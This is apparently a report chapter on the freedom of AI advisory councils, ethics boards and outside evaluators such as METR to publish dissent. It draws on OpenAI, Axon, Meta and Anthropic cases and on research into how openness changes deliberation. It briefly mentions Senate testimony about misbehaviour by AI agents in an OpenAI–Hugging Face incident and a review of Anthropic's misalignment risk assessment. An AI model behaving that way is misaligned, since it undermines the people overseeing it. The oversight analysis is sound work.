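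SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it almost certainly excludes unpaid advisers. An earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, expressly counted unpaid advisers and contractors as employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. A court would probably read SB 53's narrower wording as deliberate.

European law is broader. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, volunteers and non-executive board members as well as employees, and it applies to reports that a company has broken the AI Act. An American advising an American company might still struggle to use it. All of these laws offer little help to an adviser who only wants to tell a newspaper that the company ignored her council, because ignoring advice is lawful.

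### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner was a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI and also worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In October 2023, she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published the paper *Decoding Intentions* there. The paper examined how governments and AI companies can show that they mean what they say, focusing on *costly signals*, which are promises or actions that would hurt the sender if they proved empty.

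The paper credited OpenAI with publishing a frank account of GPT-4's risks, but argued that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed that account and pushed other companies to hurry. It also said that Anthropic, a rival, had shown restraint by holding back its Claude model until another company released something comparable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the criticism in Toner's paper; nobody accused her of revealing a secret. In an email reported by *The New York Times*, he told colleagues that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

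Altman was right that a director's criticism carries weight. Readers trust it partly because directors see the company from the inside, and a regulator might quote it. A director of an ordinary company who publicly preferred a competitor's conduct would have to justify doing so. But OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit whose stated purpose was AI that benefits humanity, so its directors owed their loyalty to that purpose before the company's sales. A paper on how to judge AI companies' promises fits that purpose fairly well.

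Altman needed the support of other directors to remove Toner. Charles Duhigg reported in *The New Yorker* that Altman approached them one at a time, and that when they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's view told Duhigg that Altman admitted handling the attempt clumsily but denied trying to manipulate the board.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The paper was not the stated reason. Toner said in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman when he tried to push her out. His reaction to the paper therefore seems to have confirmed their existing distrust. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI also found that the dismissal resulted from a loss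 of trust, not from concerns about product safety.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Executives told the directors that letting the company collapse would breach their duties, and Toner answered that a collapse could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted against him, left the board. Toner had been free to publish and Altman had no power to dismiss her, but she still lost her seat once the staff and investors sided with him.

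### The well-being council's vote

The eight members of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI cannot vote to hire or fire anyone. When OpenAI briefed them in January 2026 on its plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT, they unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They argued that erotic chat could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways around the age checks, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

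The public learned of this from the Journal in March, about two months later. Engadget reported that an OpenAI spokesperson responded by calling the feature smut rather than pornography, because it would produce text and not images, audio or video. That distinction did not address the council's worry about dependence, which written conversation alone can cause. OpenAI later postponed the launch, but it also had trouble with its age detection system, so the delay does not show that the council persuaded it.

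The members' terms of appointment are not known. In its announcement of the council, OpenAI introduced the members and described their role, but did not disclose whether they signed confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses, how long they serve or who can remove them. The way the vote became public does not settle whether they were free to speak. They may have had to keep quiet, in which case somebody broke a promise, or they may have been free to speak and preferred to argue inside the company. SB 53 would not have protected a member who complained in public, because a council member is probably not an employee and emotional dependence on a chatbot falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

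### Axon's board publishes its dissent

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 that published its advice. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

The dispute in 2022 concerned drones carrying Tasers. Axon had asked the board about a small trial in which police would use such a drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board discussed the idea for more than a year and in May voted eight to four against the trial. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far larger plan to place Taser drones in schools along with networks of cameras. The members had urged the company to hold back, and they issued a public statement against the plan the same day.

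Smith paused the project on 5 June, and on 6 June nine of the board's 12 members announced their resignations in a joint letter. They objected to the drones, to the constant surveillance the plan required, and to the company's decision to go ahead without the board's review. Smith said it was unfortunate that they had left before the company could address their questions.

The board's public dissent helped stop the project after its private vote had failed to. The board opposed the plan privately in May, and Axon overrode it within weeks. When the experts dissented publicly in June, reporters could quote them against the company, and the project stopped within three days. Other critics also attacked the plan, so the board was not solely responsible.

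By resigning, the members lost their influence over Axon's later decisions. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, the use the old board had advised against. Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who had sat on that board, criticised the test in the press. He could speak as freely as before, but without a board seat he no longer saw such plans before they were announced.

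### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's 2019 founding charter for its Oversight Board gives the board the right to publish. The board publishes its rulings about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, along with its reasons. A panel of members hears each case, and the published decision can include a minority's view but does not name the panel's members. This makes it harder to punish members for their votes, but readers cannot tell how each member voted.

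Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot withdraw what it has put into the trust, but it decides whether to add more, so the board's independence is strongest early in each round of funding. The charter lets the trustees remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for her decisions about content. Meta cannot amend the charter without the agreement of a majority of the board and of the trustees.

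Meta's Oversight Board has used its freedom to criticise the company. When it ruled in 2021 on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, it reported that Facebook had refused to answer seven of its 46 questions, including some about how Facebook's design had spread his posts. Later that year the board said Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about a system that exempted prominent users from normal moderation. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for hastily announcing looser hate speech rules without showing that it had studied their effect on human rights.

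The board could make public Meta's refusal to answer the seven questions, though it could not force Meta to answer them. A council that only briefs managers cannot publicize a refusal without breaking confidence. Board members Yoshino and Lemos have since urged AI companies to learn from the arrangement.

### How evaluators bargain over publication

An outside evaluator is in a stronger position than a council member because it can refuse the work. METR accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

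METR still needs the developers' cooperation, and this affects what it publishes even where no contract requires silence. None of the four AI companies in its pilot study could veto the report, but METR acknowledged that it had pushed back only on the redactions that mattered most. It had also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any careful evaluator drops claims it cannot defend. The comparisons are a bigger loss, because a legislator would want to know which companies had weaker safeguards.

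In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

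Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators already known to the company controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space and company hardware, and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly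 defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the withheld facts.

Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is at that level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider wider rights for SecureBio after the review. A trial period makes sense for a partner who has never handled the company's secrets. But a new evaluator writes its first reports knowing that the company will then decide whether to give it wider rights, which could discourage it from reporting embarrassing findings.

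### What METR saw at Anthropic and what readers saw

METR began its largest study of Anthropic before these terms existed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that this matters because, if each model helps to build the next, new models arrive sooner and leave less time to check that the last one is safe.

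Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, forecasts for future models and interviews with staff. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with its terms of publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic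 had asked it to hide. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic told METR that the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", worsening the risks that worried METR.

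McCandlish's argument is stronger than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy, because a faster race between developers is the danger. A security review could reasonably remove a recipe for faster training. But the same reasoning would justify hiding almost any explanation of why Anthropic is moving quickly, and the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Either commercial caution or concern for safety would have led it to make many of the same cuts, so readers cannot tell from the cuts which motive was behind them.

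METR could still publish a good deal. Most staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR also reported that it had found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

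Readers can check some of these findings better than others. The benchmark estimate has a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and Brinsa notes that it can fall anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on assumptions about the difficulty of tasks. But according to 80,000 Hours, METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up rests largely on reasoning that Anthropic redacted. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

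### Criticising the company's own report

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about the same subject. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. That estimate mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely.

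METR read the private version of the report, which was less certain. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

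In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

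The figures in the private report were non-public, so Anthropic could have redacted the comparison and left METR with only a statement of disagreement. Anthropic left the comparison in, which is good evidence that, at least here, it did not use redactions simply to avoid embarrassment. McCandlish said publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR had less evidence in May 2026, when it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on an internal survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR did not assess in that review whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report. In November it could compare the public and private accounts, and its most pointed criticism came from comparing them.

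The terms of METR's work changed several times in 2026, and not always in the direction of more freedom.

| METR's work | Could the company stop publication? | What could it remove? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies, May | No, but it could leave without public mention before approving the use of its information | Non-public facts about itself | METR flagged only redactions it thought highly relevant |
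| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI could block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | Confidential information | METR changed no conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Yes | Any part | Anthropic removed nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November | Not the main conclusions | Any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
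| Staff placed inside Anthropic, announced in October | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Narrowly defined details, which METR may challenge publicly | McCandlish described the November study as separate from this arrangement |

The October review had the weakest legal protection and the fewest cuts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had a full veto, but reported only minor changes to wording, clarity and method after the company commented. They had read only Anthropic's internal risk report. The November team saw far more information that Anthropic wanted to protect, so more of what it wrote could be redacted. The number of redactions would therefore be a poor way to compare two evaluators' independence.

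### Evaluators speaking for themselves

An evaluator's staff can also speak outside its reports. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, and on wider patterns of misbehavior by AI agents. METR had published a brief investigation of the incident a month earlier. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation for future work, so the testimony is some evidence that depending on a company for access does not always keep evaluators quiet.

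Secrecy within an evaluation organisation can make it safer for staff outside a project to comment. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved, who use code names, know which developer they are working with. Their colleagues have nothing confidential about the project to leak, much as Garwin could criticise the supersonic airliner by relying on public sources.

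Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) the day after the November assessment. She had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted report, and she wrote that her opinions were her own. She argued from the published text and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models.

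## Do limits on speech change the advice itself?

Limits on speech can change what advisers write as well as what the public reads. METR left comparisons between AI companies out of its pilot report although no contract required it to. An adviser who needs the goodwill of the people she assesses may soften a finding before anyone asks her to.

### Blocking, self-censorship and selection

An executive *blocks* a warning by keeping what the members have written from the public. Members *censor themselves* when they leave the same worry out of the report, or put it so mildly that nobody acts on it. *Selection* changes who the members are. People who would have raised the worry never get a seat, lose it or resign, and those who remain may sincerely see nothing to worry about.

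A minister who blocks publication of a warning still knows what her experts think. If they censor themselves, or if she has appointed only people who agree with her, she doesn't hear the warning. So even a minister who doesn't care about public debate has a reason to want advisers who can safely disagree with her.

Blocking is also easier to discover than self-censorship or selection, because a blocked report is a document that a member can leak or a citizen can sue to obtain. A worry that nobody wrote down exists only in people's memories, and a rejected candidate never saw the evidence. Self-censorship and selection may therefore be more common than the public record suggests.

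### What a board's silence is worth

Suppose that one in five AI systems of a certain kind is dangerous, and that a board examines 1,000 of them. It warns about 80 percent of the dangerous systems and, by mistake, about 10 percent of the safe ones. That makes 160 correct warnings and 80 false alarms. The board says nothing about the other 760 systems, and only 40 of those are dangerous. Its silence about a system therefore lowers the chance of danger from 20 percent to 5.3 percent:

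(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 = 5.3%

If the executive blocks 75 percent of both the correct and the incorrect warnings, the public sees 60 warnings instead of 240, and 160 of the 940 systems without a published warning are dangerous.

| | Board speaks freely | Executive blocks 75% of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Published warnings | 240 | 60 |
| Systems without a warning | 760 | 940 |
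| Dangerous systems among those without a warning | 40 | 160 |
| Chance of danger if there is no warning | 5.3% | 17.0% |
| Chance of danger if there is a warning | 66.7% | 66.7% |

A hospital might buy any system with less than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it wrongly believes the board is free to speak, it takes silence to mean a 5.3 percent chance of danger and is willing to buy all 940 systems that drew no warning. These include 160 dangerous ones, four times as many as it would accept with a free board. A hospital that knows about the blocking avoids this mistake, but it learns almost nothing from the board's silence, since the 17 percent chance of danger is close to the 20 percent it started with.

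Developers of safe systems also lose sales if buyers can't tell whether a board is free to speak. A hospital that thinks the board is equally likely to be free or blocked should put the chance that a system is dangerous at 11.8 percent when the board says nothing. It then buys none of the systems, although most of them are safe.

Outsiders have trouble detecting the blocking because the warnings that get through are as reliable as before, as the last row of the table shows. Finding those warnings sound therefore doesn't establish that the board is free to speak. An executive that blocked mainly the well-founded warnings, because weak ones are easy to rebut, would do more harm than the example assumes.

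The arithmetic is the same if members withhold three quarters of their warnings themselves. The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures for an AI board.

### Why advisers kept quiet

In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel tried to explain why American science advisers seldom went public in the 1960s and early 1970s. They wrote that officials expected an adviser to accept the final decision quietly or "get off the team". An adviser who spoke out expected to lose access to officials and inside information. He could also reasonably fear that a "yes man" would replace him, since few advisers would press an unwelcome view on a powerful official. Years of bad advice might then outweigh the good of correcting the record once. Most advisers also doubted that speaking out would work.

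Even an adviser who faces no threat and cares only about the public could decide to stay silent for these reasons.

Advisers also faced more personal pressures. A scientist reached a senior committee after years on lesser ones, and his standing among colleagues depended partly on his connections in Washington. He might direct a laboratory whose staff would suffer if the administration turned against him. Scientists had hardly discussed what an adviser owes the public, so new advisers tended to learn the rules from the officials they advised. Some professional norms also discouraged speaking publicly. The Operations Research Society of America told its members to report their results only to the organisation that had sponsored the study, unless it authorised them to share the results more widely.

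Primack and von Hippel thought that advisers also overestimated their future influence. People in the middle of a political fight learn how little they can achieve and lower their hopes by perhaps a factor of ten. An adviser deciding whether to speak compares this realistic estimate of his present influence with a still inflated one of his future influence. Waiting for a more important occasion therefore always looks sensible, and he may never speak. For almost 15 years, the Food and Nutrition Board of the National Academy of Sciences repeatedly warned the Food and Drug Administration about the public's heavy use of cyclamates, which are artificial sweeteners. The agency ignored the warnings, but the board's members did not make them public.

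The account relies on case studies of controversies and on how its authors, who were campaigning for more openness, interpreted other people's motives. Their claim about miscalculation is plausible but untested. Advisers may also have overestimated the danger of speaking out, since Garwin kept his seat for about two years after testifying. But fear of losing access can keep people quiet even if officials seldom take it away.

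Some advisers left instead. In summer 1966 a group of scientists working for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon contractor, concluded in a secret report that bombing North Vietnam was not working. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used their conclusions in a memorandum to President Johnson opposing more bombing, but failed to persuade him. The Pentagon adopted part of the group's alternative, an electronic barrier against infiltration, but kept bombing. One of the study's leaders resigned from all his government advisory posts. "I was a dupe," he told Primack and von Hippel. His resignation was understandable, but it meant the government lost a sceptical adviser.

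### Who gets a seat

Officials have to rely on their advisers' political as well as scientific judgement, so they tend to appoint people who share their politics. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, illustrates this with Anne Cahn's research on the missile defence debate. Almost all the presidential science advisers who supported deployment also advised the Defense Department. The only members of the Pentagon's panels who opposed it were those who also advised the president.

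One could thus predict a scientist's position on a technical question from who had appointed him. Persuasion might explain part of the pattern, because Pentagon advisers spent more time with Pentagon officials. But Cahn also found that supporters and opponents differed strikingly in general political outlook, which suggests that many held their views before they joined. The remedy in that period was competing advice from rival bodies. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy wanted a treaty to limit nuclear tests, and their own science committee helped them answer alarming predictions from experts at the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission.

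Selection can also exclude outspoken people whatever their opinions. Pamuk's *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* describes how the organisers of scientific assessments of problems such as acid rain and ozone depletion did not invite scientists who had publicly expressed political views, even if they were the most competent researchers in the field, because they wanted the panels to look neutral. This motive is more respectable than the Home Office's when it vetted candidates for the drugs council, but young researchers would still learn that speaking out can keep them off advisory panels.

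### What scientists say about pressure

Surveys of government scientists include direct questions about interference and self-censorship, but few recipients reply. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, worked with a survey centre at Iowa State University to survey 63,000 scientific experts at 16 US agencies (Common Dreams, *New Survey of 63,000 Scientists Across 16 US Agencies*, 2018). About 4,200 replied, roughly 7 percent.

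An average of 50 percent of respondents across the agencies surveyed agreed that "consideration of political interests" hindered science-based decisions, according to SEJ's *Federal Agencies*. Hundreds reported that someone had censored their work or wording, and hundreds said they had censored themselves to avoid becoming a political target, according to a press release carried by Common Dreams (2018).

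With a response rate this low, the percentages are weak evidence about federal scientists in general. If none of the people who didn't respond shared the complaint about political interests, the true share would be 3 or 4 percent instead of 50. Scientists with grievances had more reason to answer, but frightened scientists had a reason not to, so the percentages could be too high or too low. The absolute numbers are more reliable, because hundreds of people did report censoring themselves. The Canadian union's 2013 survey had a higher response rate, about 26 percent.

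*Getting Science Back on Track* (Desikan and Carter, 2023) reported better morale and improved scientific integrity in a later survey under President Biden. The same advocacy group ran both surveys, but the later one covered only six agencies, so the results are not strictly comparable. The improvement still fits the Canadian evidence, where fewer scientists felt unable to speak after the rules changed.

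University scientists matter more here than agency staff because advisory committees recruit from universities. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* reprints an article by the researchers who ran a recent survey of academics. The survey had 280 respondents at 131 universities, and 87 percent said the second Trump administration's policies had changed research priorities, according to Ground News' *We Asked US Researchers How the Trump Administration's Science Policies Have Affected*. In a survey described by The Wildlife Society, 48 percent of respondents mentioned silencing or pressure to censor their own language in reports, grant proposals and public communications. "Climate change" was among the terms they avoided. Neither result shows how often advisers have softened a conclusion, since avoiding a phrase in a grant application may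 leave the research unchanged.

Government-commissioned research is a closer parallel to an advisory report, because the sponsor usually sees the draft. A 2006 survey of Australian public health academics had a much higher response rate, at 46 percent, with 302 replies. About a fifth of respondents had personally experienced government suppression of their work in the previous five and a half years. In about two thirds of the incidents, officials had toned down, delayed or prohibited a publication. Academics whose work had been suppressed were probably still more likely to reply, but even if none of the non-respondents had experienced suppression, the figure would be nearly 10 percent of everyone surveyed.

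These surveys measure how often people feel pressure, but they can't show that pressure made the advice worse. Britain's early response to COVID-19 comes closer to showing that. Government modellers were predicting between 250,000 and 500,000 deaths, but the main scientific advisory group did not seriously consider recommending a lockdown. Pamuk reports from interviews with members that this was partly because they believed a lockdown would not be politically acceptable. No one had forbidden them to discuss it. They may have been right about what the public would accept in February 2020. But ministers were better placed to judge what was politically possible, and they could not weigh an option their advisers had already discarded.

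### The case for confidential advice

Many officials believe that secrecy makes advice franker. James Madison thought that the delegates who wrote the American Constitution in 1787 would have hidden their real opinions if they had met in public. An adviser can more easily tell a minister that a plan is foolish if the remark won't appear in a newspaper, and a minister who fears embarrassment may not ask for advice. OpenAI's well-being council unanimously objected to adult mode in private, which shows that a body can be blunt when its advice isn't public.

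In 1993, Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that members of the Fed's interest-rate committee tested many new ideas on each other, rejected most of them and often changed their minds. He said they could not do this if their half-thought-through notions would soon be public, and he predicted that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Greenspan argued that publicity would make the discussion worse. His argument doesn't depend on loyalty to anyone, and researchers have been able to test its prediction.

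### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Since the 1970s, Federal Reserve staff had taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later applied the same rule to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said afterwards.

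Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and then the committee voted. After 1993 members were less likely to disagree aloud with his proposal, even after adjusting for economic conditions and forecasts.

Meade and Stasavage also checked whether the new policy affected votes. The committee had always published its votes, so they should not have changed, and they didn't. Members did become less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it, according to Meade and Stasavage. Publicity thus seems to have reduced a kind of disagreement that members expressed only in private. Such disagreement had not been very common. Meade (2005) found that, over the whole period, voting members disagreed with the proposed rate 11.8 percent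 of the time and nonvoting members 19.3 percent.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied the same period with software that sorts words into topics. They followed the 19 members serving when the news broke. In discussions of interest rate policy, the average member spoke 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. The use of numbers rose by 45 percent. Members were evidently reading prepared remarks, much as Greenspan had predicted.

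The economy and other things also changed in those years, and staff began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions. The researchers therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members should care more about publicity because outsiders know less about their ability. Newcomers reduced their questions by more than colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve did, and the difference was about half the earlier average number of questions. Newcomers also became somewhat less likely to use the language of dissent.

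But publicity also seems to have made them work harder. In the earlier part of the meeting, when members describe the economy from prepared notes, the newcomers cited more data and raised a wider range of topics. Their topics also came up more often in what Greenspan and the others said at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. They did not conclude that interest-rate decisions had improved, and later mentions of a member's topics are only a rough sign that the member said something useful.

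The two studies agree less on dissent than on questions and statements. Hansen and colleagues found no significant change in the average member's willingness to dissent. When they applied their comparison of newer and longer-serving members to Meade and Stasavage's measure of disagreement, the result was in the same direction but not significant. The evidence that publicity made meetings more scripted is therefore stronger than the evidence that it discouraged dissent.

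This probably applies to advisory bodies too, because the committee, although it makes decisions, has in practice behaved rather like a group advising one person. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in interest rates has historically passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have had a weak effect. An AI board whose discussions might become public would probably also see more prepared statements and fewer naive questions, and the effect could be larger if publication came after weeks instead of five years.

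The finding does not support prior clearance, though, because the 1993 change concerned whether outsiders would learn who had said what during deliberations. The public could learn the committee's decisions and votes both before and after that year, although until 1994 they came out only after the following meeting.

### An experiment with coloured jars

Fehrler and Hughes (2018) tested the same idea in a laboratory, without the complications of real politics. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* presents a theory of committees whose members want to look competent, and a test of it on students. The October 2016 version describes the design and results in detail.

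The 132 students in Zurich worked in groups of three, with two voters and one observer. In each of 20 rounds the voters decided whether a hidden jar was blue or red. Each voter had a 25 percent chance of being well informed, which meant seeing a ball that was certain to match the jar. Otherwise the voter saw a ball drawn from a jar with 11 balls of its own colour and nine of the other, so it matched the jar only 55 percent of the time. The voters took a straw poll, chatted online for 90 seconds and voted. The group's answer was blue unless both voted red. The observer then estimated how likely each voter was to have been well informed. The higher this estimate, the more the voter was paid, whether or not the group was right.

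The groups differed in what the observer could see. Everyone learned the true colour and the group's decision in every case.

| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each person's vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

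When the observer could follow the discussion, poorly informed voters pretended to know more than they did. About half of the voters who claimed to be well informed were lying, compared with fewer than 1 percent when the observer saw only the group's decision and about 8 percent when he also saw the votes. Poorly informed voters also stuck to their first opinion more often when a better-informed partner disagreed, because changing their minds looked like admitting they knew less. Since red needed both votes, many groups wrongly chose blue as a result.

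The overall gap between 27.0 and 33.3 percent is not much larger than chance might produce in an experiment this size. The difference between the colours is much clearer. For a safety board, the effect of openness would therefore depend on what happens when members disagree. If both members had to agree before the board could warn, publishing their discussion might double the number of missed warnings. But if both had to agree before a product could go on sale, it might cut dangerous approvals by nearly half.

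The middle row weakens the case for having members publish individual opinions. The theory predicted that making votes public would do no harm if the discussion stayed private, but groups under that rule made nearly as many mistakes as the fully open ones. One reason was that some well-informed voters misled their partners in the straw poll, apparently to stand out. Fehrler and Hughes measured this in a game where voters gained from looking cleverer than their partners and had no stake in the group's success. Professors on an AI board already have reputations, and most would care whether the system was safe, but the result is still a reason to expect some posturing when a board publishes every member's vote.

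Unlike a minister, the observer in this game did not want any particular answer, so the experiment tests the fear of looking foolish but not the fear of displeasing the person who appointed you. Closed meetings can relieve the first fear by keeping the public out, but they do little about the second because the appointing authority's staff are usually in the room.

### Private discussion, public conclusions

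Secret advice isn't always frank. In 1976 a soldier at an American army base died of swine flu, and the government's vaccine committee, ACIP, recommended producing a vaccine but not yet giving it to people. The director of the Centers for Disease Control wanted to go further. Pamuk recounts that the director polled the members by telephone on whether they would *oppose* immunising every citizen within three months, and all of them agreed or acquiesced. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, which was later linked to a rare nerve disease, and the pandemic never came. The members had little to fear from the public in a private call, but they were asked whether they would stand in the way, and it is harder to say yes to that than to a question about the evidence.

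Publishing advisers' conclusions can also expose their mistakes. *The Advisor's Dilemma* describes an advisory panel that told the Environmental Protection Agency the herbicide 2,4,5-T was safe. Somebody leaked the panel's report, which allowed independent scientists to criticise it, and the agency's administrator rejected the recommendation.

On this evidence, the best arrangement is probably to let members talk privately and publish their conclusions. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee does something similar. Its members debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank agreed to publish transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting.

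The President's Science Advisory Committee worked this way when it studied pesticides in 1962 and 1963. Garwin had urged it to act after reading Rachel Carson's articles on DDT's harm to wildlife. A panel of nine met in private for eight months. It heard from chemical companies, spent nearly a day with Carson, and had what one member called a "long hot session" with Agriculture Department officials, who went ahead with the spraying programme the panel opposed. The panel concluded that the government should aim to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides. President Kennedy released the report in May 1963 and said he had already asked agencies to carry out its recommendations.

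*The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* contrasts this with an earlier National Academy of Sciences committee on pesticides and wildlife. Everything in that committee's reports needed unanimous approval, and several members had close ties to the Agriculture Department or to pesticide manufacturers. Its report gave two pages to the wildlife that farm pesticides killed. The membership and the unanimity rule are better explanations than secrecy for why one group was so much blunter, since both deliberated in private.

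Kennedy liked the report, so his decision to publish it doesn't show that the arrangement was secure. Garwin's panel on the supersonic airliner also met in private, and the Nixon White House withheld the panel's report.

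## How can a charter protect secrets without giving the executive a veto?

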